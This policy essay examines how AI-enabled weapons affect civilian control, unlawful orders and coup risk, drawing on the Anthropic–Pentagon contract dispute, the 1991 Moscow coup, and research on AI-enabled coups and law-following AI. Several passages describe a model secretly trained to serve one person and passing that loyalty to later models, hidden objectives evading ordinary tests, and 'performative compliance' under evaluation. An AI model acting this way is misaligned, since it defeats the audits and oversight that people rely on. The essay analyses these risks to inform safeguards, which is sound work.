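A manufacturer often knows best how its product fails. Aircraft makers set speed and weight limits, and few people would consider this a challenge to civilian control of the air force. If a company's tests show that a model cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, refusing to sell it for that purpose protects troops as well as bystanders, because a government order to sell it would not make it more accurate.

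The word "lawful" also protects people only where a law applies, and no US statute requires a person to approve each target. If a department can change many of the rules itself, as with Directive 3000.09, its promise to do only what is lawful may commit it to little beyond what it already wanted to do.

A supplier's refusal to sell is not a veto if the government can buy from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Lin confirmed that the department was free to choose one. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, but the military continued its work on targeting software with other companies. Refusal would be closer to a veto if only one company could do the job, so governments need alternatives for any AI they depend on.

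### When the law is silent

Suppose the department wants a language model to choose targets for a swarm of drones, and no statute addresses the plan. Under the argument for elected control, the President may proceed and Congress may stop the plan. But if Congress does nothing, legislators may approve of the plan, disagree about it or have never heard of it. If they do pass a bill against it, the President can veto the bill. "Elected government" includes the legislature as well as the executive, so the argument is much weaker when only the executive has considered the question.

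A supplier's refusal could give Congress time to decide. It could also alert legislators, as Anthropic's public stand helped to do before senators drafted their bills. But a company free to refuse could also withhold software for defending a city because the company's owner opposed the war. A refusal shows one company's view, which may be quite different from what voters want.

Anthropic's two kinds of objection therefore deserve different treatment. If the company claims that its model is unreliable for some purpose, independent testers can check, and the department should not use the model for that purpose until they have. A claim that a use would damage democracy should go to the legislature. The company may decline a new contract on those grounds, but it should not withdraw support during an operation it agreed to supply.

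### When the order is unlawful

Neither argument supports obeying a commander who orders the software to list unarmed refugees as targets. An "any lawful use" contract does not authorise the order, and officers have a duty to refuse it. The practical question is who would recognise that the order was unlawful.

Supporters of elected control can answer that officers, military lawyers and courts are better placed than a company to judge whether an order is lawful. An engineer who sees an order to attack a house may not know that soldiers are firing from it. This argument is persuasive for difficult cases, but governments rarely describe their own orders as unlawful. The Trump administration says its strikes on suspected drug boats are legal, but many lawyers disagree. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers would in practice decide what the contract allowed unless a court intervened.

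Suppliers offer limited protection against unlawful orders. Anthropic could not have refused an order that it could not see. A model trained to reject war crimes might refuse to attack people the commander described as refugees, but it would have little reason to refuse if the commander called them fighters. An officer watching live video could see the children among them. Replacing such officers with software would remove a check that no usage policy can restore, and it might also let very few people control a great deal of force.

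### Contracts, statutes, disclosure and fault reports

Governments and suppliers have four practical ways to handle these limits, and each helps with different parts of the four tests.

| Arrangement | Authority | Information | Intervention | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the contract | Officials and a company set the rule | Users may never see it | The supplier can end the contract, but rarely stop one use | Mostly between the two parties |
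| Limits in statute | Legislators set one rule for every supplier | Anyone can read it | Officers can cite it when they refuse an order | Courts and legislators can enforce it |
| Disclosure of terms to legislators | Shows who agreed to each limit | Tells legislators what officials bought | Gives them time to change the law or budget | Lets them question the officials responsible |
| Supplier duty to report faults | No direct effect | Warns commanders about failures | Lets them suspend the model | Shows who knew about a fault, and when |

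Contracts are the quickest to write and can address one product's weaknesses, so they suit technical limits, such as a ban on using a model in languages it handles badly. They are a poor place for a democracy's main rules on force, because they expire and the two parties can change them privately. A civilian affected by a breach would also usually have no right to sue.

A statute avoids those problems, though its wording needs the same care as the exceptions in the Kelly and Beyer bills. It could also make disputes like Anthropic's less likely. If the law required a person to approve attacks by unreliable systems, a company could accept "any lawful use" without giving up that protection, and the department would not have to negotiate it with every supplier.

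Disclosure would help legislators see where a statute is missing. In 2026 the public learned about the contested terms mainly from the press and the companies' statements. Under a better rule, the defence committees would receive every usage restriction, and every later change to one, within a fixed period such as 30 days. The rule should cover subcontracts, because one limited to direct contracts could have missed Claude Gov. Committees could keep operational details secret while publishing the general limits.

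Fault reporting matters most once the software is in use. A supplier with thousands of customers may discover that a model misreads dates in satellite images long before a targeting unit does. A US procurement clause introduced in 2019 required suppliers of certain parts to report counterfeits and serious defects within 60 days, but it exempted commercial products, a category under which governments often buy AI. Sixty days is also too long for targeting software, because a headquarters handling 1,000 targets a day would process 60,000 before the deadline. Three days would be more reasonable for any fault that could affect the choice of a target.

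The armed forces would have to report errors to the supplier as well, since Anthropic could not view military prompts and so could not find errors that occurred only in military work. They could describe an error without revealing the operation.

Suppliers also need assurance that they will not lose their business over an unwelcome report. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how people might misuse the technology. When a company loses federal work after publicly calling its own product unreliable, its competitors have a reason to keep quiet about faults in theirs. A legal duty to report, with protection against retaliation, would give their engineers a stronger reason to speak up.

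## Preventing abuse by those at the top of the chain

A supplier can warn an army that its software picks the wrong targets, but fault reports don't help when the software works as intended and the order is a crime. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to seize the parliament building. Every commander could pass the order down correctly and record it, and troops would still be sent to the parliament, where the remaining protection would be that they might refuse to carry out the order.

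### The duty to refuse

Customary international law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. It requires combatants to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, according to Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. Subordinates who obey such an order can be guilty of the resulting crime even if they did not realise it was unlawful, because they should have known.

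The best-known test of what "manifestly" means comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, border police received orders to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew. Villagers from Kafr Qasim who had not heard about the curfew were still coming home from work, and the police killed nearly 50 of them. In some neighbouring villages, officers with the same orders let people go home. A military court convicted eight men and held that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it "like a black flag". All eight were free by 1960, and the brigade commander, whom another court tried, paid a token fine of one coin.

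National laws vary in how much guidance they give soldiers on whether to obey an order. German soldiers must not obey an order that would involve a crime, and they need not obey one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) explains that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. Courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. A soldier who refuses may face a court martial, where a judge decides whether the order was lawful. Obeying an unlawful order is not a separate offence, so a soldier who obeys one risks punishment only if the act was a crime and an ordinary person would have known that the order was unlawful.

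The US strikes on suspected drug boats show how hard it can be for troops to refuse an order that may be illegal. Maurer counts at least 35 strikes in 2025 and writes that most expert commentators considered them illegal. But the order reached drone operators through the normal chain of command and served a military mission, so nothing in the official guidance marked it as patently unlawful. The Justice Department had also written a classified legal opinion on the strikes, which makes refusal very hard, according to ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* The legal expert it interviewed warned that "service members disobey at their peril". Troops can ask a military lawyer for advice, but Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025.

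### Moscow, August 1991

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders helped defeat a coup in the Soviet Union. On 18 August 1991, a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service had President Mikhail Gorbachev detained at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow. The troops received their orders through the ordinary chain of command. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building. Tens of thousands of people gathered around it, and several tank crews changed sides.

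The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, using the KGB's Alpha and Vympel commando units supported by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Officers in the commando units refused to take part because they judged that an assault would cause a massacre. Commanders of the supporting troops also held back. Participants later disagreed about who refused first and whether a final order ever reached them, but the assault did not happen. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

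Conscience was only part of the reason. In January 1991 Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an operation that killed 14 civilians. Soviet leaders then avoided responsibility for it, and in August some Alpha officers feared that their superiors would abandon them again. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a few visible refusals can change what other officers do. Drones running the same program would keep following orders even if a neighbouring unit changed sides.

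### How machines could remove the check

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published the most detailed version of this argument, *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could manage without them. They describe three ways this might happen:

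- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state alone, perhaps citing efficiency or a foreign threat. When an unlawful order comes, nobody is left to refuse it.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. The model helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on. The armed forces test one of these, find nothing wrong and install it in their weapons.
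- A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking. They use it to plan a takeover or to seize other people's weapons.

The argument depends on the assumptions that AI will match or exceed the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, that armed forces will give it control of enough weapons, and that nobody else will have comparable AI to resist with. A coup may not need many weapons, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Making AI openly loyal to a leader requires the least advanced technology of the three routes to a coup, and it requires no secrecy. It could look like ordinary military modernisation until the leader ordered the coup.

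In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's main fear about AI-enabled weapons in democracies is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated around the world by one powerful AI, that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. AI surveillance could first produce a list of everyone who disagreed with the government. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and ranks AI companies, including his own, lower.

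His scenario depends on AI much more powerful than today's, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Conquering other countries would probably also require a long lead over rivals, but he warns that even evenly matched powers could each use such AI to repress their own people. He also wants democracies to have such AI so that they can resist autocracies, which means building much of what he fears. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, but his point about numbers does not depend on the company's motive.

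A simple calculation illustrates that point. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If software lets two people run the same operation, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 19%. This figure assumes that refusals are independent, which they are not in practice, because a leader can choose loyal people and one refusal may encourage others. A single refusal does not always stop an operation, though the person who refuses may warn a court or a journalist.

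Replacing human officials with machines would also remove the fear of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that serve their principals without regard for the law. A human official who breaks the law for a superior risks prison, which an AI henchman would not fear. This has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The people who carry out a president's unlawful order may now be the only ones a prosecutor can charge.

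### Objections to the coup argument

Soldiers often obey unlawful orders, so machines may be removing a weak protection. Alpha obeyed in Vilnius, and the police obeyed at Kafr Qasim. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead Chinese troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him and a court martial sent him to prison, and the army killed hundreds of people or more without him. Civilians also give way. In 2025 a court barred DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, from Social Security records, but many employees kept providing access because they feared dismissal, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*

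However, Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 US paratroopers in the late 1970s, in which the most committed and highest-ranking were the most likely to support obeying legal orders but not clearly illegal ones. Survey answers may not predict what soldiers would actually do. A stronger counterargument is that a plotter cannot know in advance who will refuse. The Soviet plotters had good reason to expect Alpha to obey, but it refused, and this uncertainty may deter other leaders from trying.

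Weapons also need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people could refuse to help a leader seize power. At present this is a strong check. Someone had to charge and launch each of the ten drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar, and a swarm of a million would need a huge workforce. But technicians may not know what a mission is for, and withholding fuel works slowly. The 1991 Moscow coup lasted three days, while drones with full batteries could seize a parliament in an hour. The dictator would then have to keep the technicians working, which is difficult, but many dictators have managed it.

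A third difficulty is that the plotter would have to trust the AI. In a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader points out that someone who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use people to control the AI, and might lose power to it. That risk is a good reason not to attempt such a coup, though a reckless leader may do so anyway.

AI-enabled weapons that always follow orders could protect a democracy from its generals or help them seize power, depending on whose orders the weapons accept and who can change that setting. If the Soviet tanks used in the August 1991 coup attempt had been crewless and obeyed only Gorbachev, the plotters could not have used them. But the defence minister was one of the plotters, and if the tanks had obeyed him, there would have been no crews to change sides.

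### Authorisation by separate institutions

Requiring several people to authorise an action is an old precaution. US nuclear forces use a two-person rule so that no single officer can launch a missile. But both officers are under the president's command, so the rule does not restrain the president, who can order a launch alone. To prevent abuse from the top, at least one person whose authorisation is required must belong to an institution that the leader cannot command or dismiss.

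Amodei suggests that oversight of powerful AI may have to involve branches of government other than the executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature could put both ideas into practice by requiring extra keys to use autonomous weapons inside the country, or to place more than a fixed number of them under one commander. Routine missions abroad would not need the extra keys.

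Requiring extra approvals can also block urgent, lawful action. If three people must all agree, and each can be reached in time 95% of the time, all three will be available only about 86% of the time. If any two are enough, enough people will be available over 99% of the time. But two officials from the executive could then approve an action on their own, so the rule should require one of the two to be a judge or an officer of the legislature.

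Judges already do similar work for surveillance. US intelligence agencies generally need a court order to wiretap suspected spies inside the country, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within seven days. A check that could come seven days late would be useless against a coup, so armed drones over the capital would need the second authorization before launch.

American lawyers would probably argue that such a rule interferes with the president's power as commander-in-chief, much as a committee veto would conflict with *Chadha*. Congress would have a stronger legal position if it refused to buy weapons that could operate inside the country without a court's key, since it controls what equipment the armed forces have.

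### Limits on domestic use

Many democracies restrict the use of soldiers against their own citizens. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president do so in some emergencies. Germany's constitution permits the government to use soldiers against organised armed rebels if the police cannot cope, and either chamber of parliament can order it to stop.

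The German rule is better suited to stopping abuse from the top because the people who can end the deployment are not the ones who ordered it. Court rulings may take longer. The administration sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a federal judge did not rule until September that it had used them illegally. The government appealed.

Software could enforce a limit immediately, for example by preventing drones from arming inside national borders. But whoever controls the software can redraw the boundary, and a country that might need to defend its own territory would want to keep that ability. Who can change the boundary therefore matters more than where it is drawn. The limits should cover AI that finds people as well as weapons that attack them. Amodei would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

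### Independent logs and audits

The logs that help investigators after a mistaken strike can also reveal preparations for abuse, but someone outside the executive must receive them in time, because nobody would be able to act on them after a successful coup. A change in who may command a weapon, or the loading of target maps of the capital, could trigger an automatic message to a court and the leaders of both main parties.

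The person who keeps the logs also needs protection from dismissal, because an official whom the president can fire is only as independent as the president allows. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the US Department of Defense.

Audits for hidden loyalties check whether a supplier or a foreign spy has tampered with a model. Ordinary tests may not reveal such tampering, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could chat with the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Government auditors would therefore need much deeper access than a normal customer has.

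The experiment is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a skilled saboteur might hide it better. Auditors must also check that the version they examined is the one in the weapon. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control everything. A drone whose specification openly required it to obey every presidential order would still pass an audit for hidden loyalties.

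### Systems built to refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the missing restraint into the AI itself. A law-following AI would be loyal to the people it serves, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. To do this, it would have to find the relevant law, apply it to the facts and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving an AI agent government power, officials should verify that it obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to.

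Lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle to building AI that follows the law. In one set of tests, GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly applied legal rules to facts 82.2% of the time but correctly recalled the rules only 59.2% of the time. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades in law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Workshop participants raised harder problems, including whether such a system should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and whether people would accept rigid enforcement of every rule.

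Even democracies disagree about when the law permits force. On 11 September 2001, US leaders authorised pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a statute that allowed such shootdowns, partly because it treated innocent passengers as objects. The designers of a law-following air defence system would therefore need to specify which country's law applied, because an instruction to obey "the law" would be ambiguous.

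The executive could also write the legal opinion that the model relies on. A classified memo may make it hard for a drone operator to refuse an order, but a model instructed to treat such memos as binding would have no basis for refusing. A leader could also give the model false information, or change the law before giving the order.

Proving that a system will keep refusing is also difficult. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully during tests but not when oversight weakens. A model that only appeared to have this restraint could be worse than an obviously obedient one, because officials might remove human safeguards they believed were no longer needed.

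### Machine refusal against civilian control

If a weapon can refuse orders, its software may reject an attack that an elected government has lawfully ordered. The programmers would then have in effect overruled the voters' representatives. But a weapon that can never refuse removes a restraint on the government that human soldiers have historically provided.

O'Keefe and colleagues favour refusal and argue that it is legitimate because the limits come from the law, not from a company's moral views. Davidson and colleagues also want military AI to refuse to help with coups. The US Department of Defense has taken the other side in its dealings with suppliers. Its leaders want the department's own officials to decide which orders are lawful, as the "any lawful use" dispute with Anthropic showed, though they do not claim a right to give unlawful orders. The two sides would probably agree about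 an order to shoot prisoners, but they disagree about who should decide doubtful cases, such as the boat strikes.

*The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a professional code that requires officers to obey lawful orders, to protect civilian control, and to disobey unethical ones, to prevent civilians from misusing the military. An officer cannot meet both requirements when an order is lawful but unethical, and human officers have never fully resolved this conflict. A law-following machine would obey the order.

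There are several possible compromises:

| Design | If a lawful order looks doubtful | If a leader gives a criminal order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon refuses outright | The mission fails | The weapon does not attack | Designers' mistakes override commanders |
| The weapon halts and refers the order to a second authority | The mission is late | The second authority can block the attack | That authority may be loyal to the leader, or unreachable |
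| The weapon obeys once a named person overrides its warning | The delay is short | The attack goes ahead but leaves evidence | Any punishment comes too late for the victims |
| The law requires one human operator for every 20 weapons | The operators decide | The operators can refuse | More staff, who may still obey |

The last design keeps the human check instead of imitating it. A swarm of 10,000 drones would need 500 operators, each able to ground 20 drones. Using that many operators would lose much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive.

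Halting an order and referring it for review resembles what Maurer recommends for people. Maurer would keep the presumption that orders are lawful, but would require or encourage subordinates with doubts to ask a superior for clarification, and would have military lawyers review the order. Referral especially suits machines because most of their refusals would probably be mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the software stops 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would stop 9 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. If each refusal were final, about 100 lawful missions would fail. If a lawyer and a commander outside the unit instead spent five minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews would take about nine hours.

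A referral system needs a rule for when nobody responds to a referral. An attack on a building can usually wait, so the weapon should stay on the ground. A system shooting down incoming missiles should keep firing, because a pause could kill the people it protects. No weapon should be able to refuse an order to stop. This partly addresses the concern about civilian control, because elected leaders could always end an attack, even if the system sometimes kept them from starting one.

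When a president gives a doubtful order, there is no higher commander to refer it to, and a presidential appointee is a poor substitute. For a short list of extreme cases, such as attacks on the legislature, the courts or unarmed citizens at home, the second authority should be outside the executive, like the holder of the second key. If Congress wrote into law a rule requiring machines to refuse certain orders, the rule would not put machines above elected government, because Congress is also part of civilian control.

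The rule would not constrain a president who could delete it with a software update, so changing it should require the same keys as overriding it. Inspectors could check both protections on a test range by giving an unarmed weapon a plainly criminal order and then trying to remove the rule with only one official's credentials.
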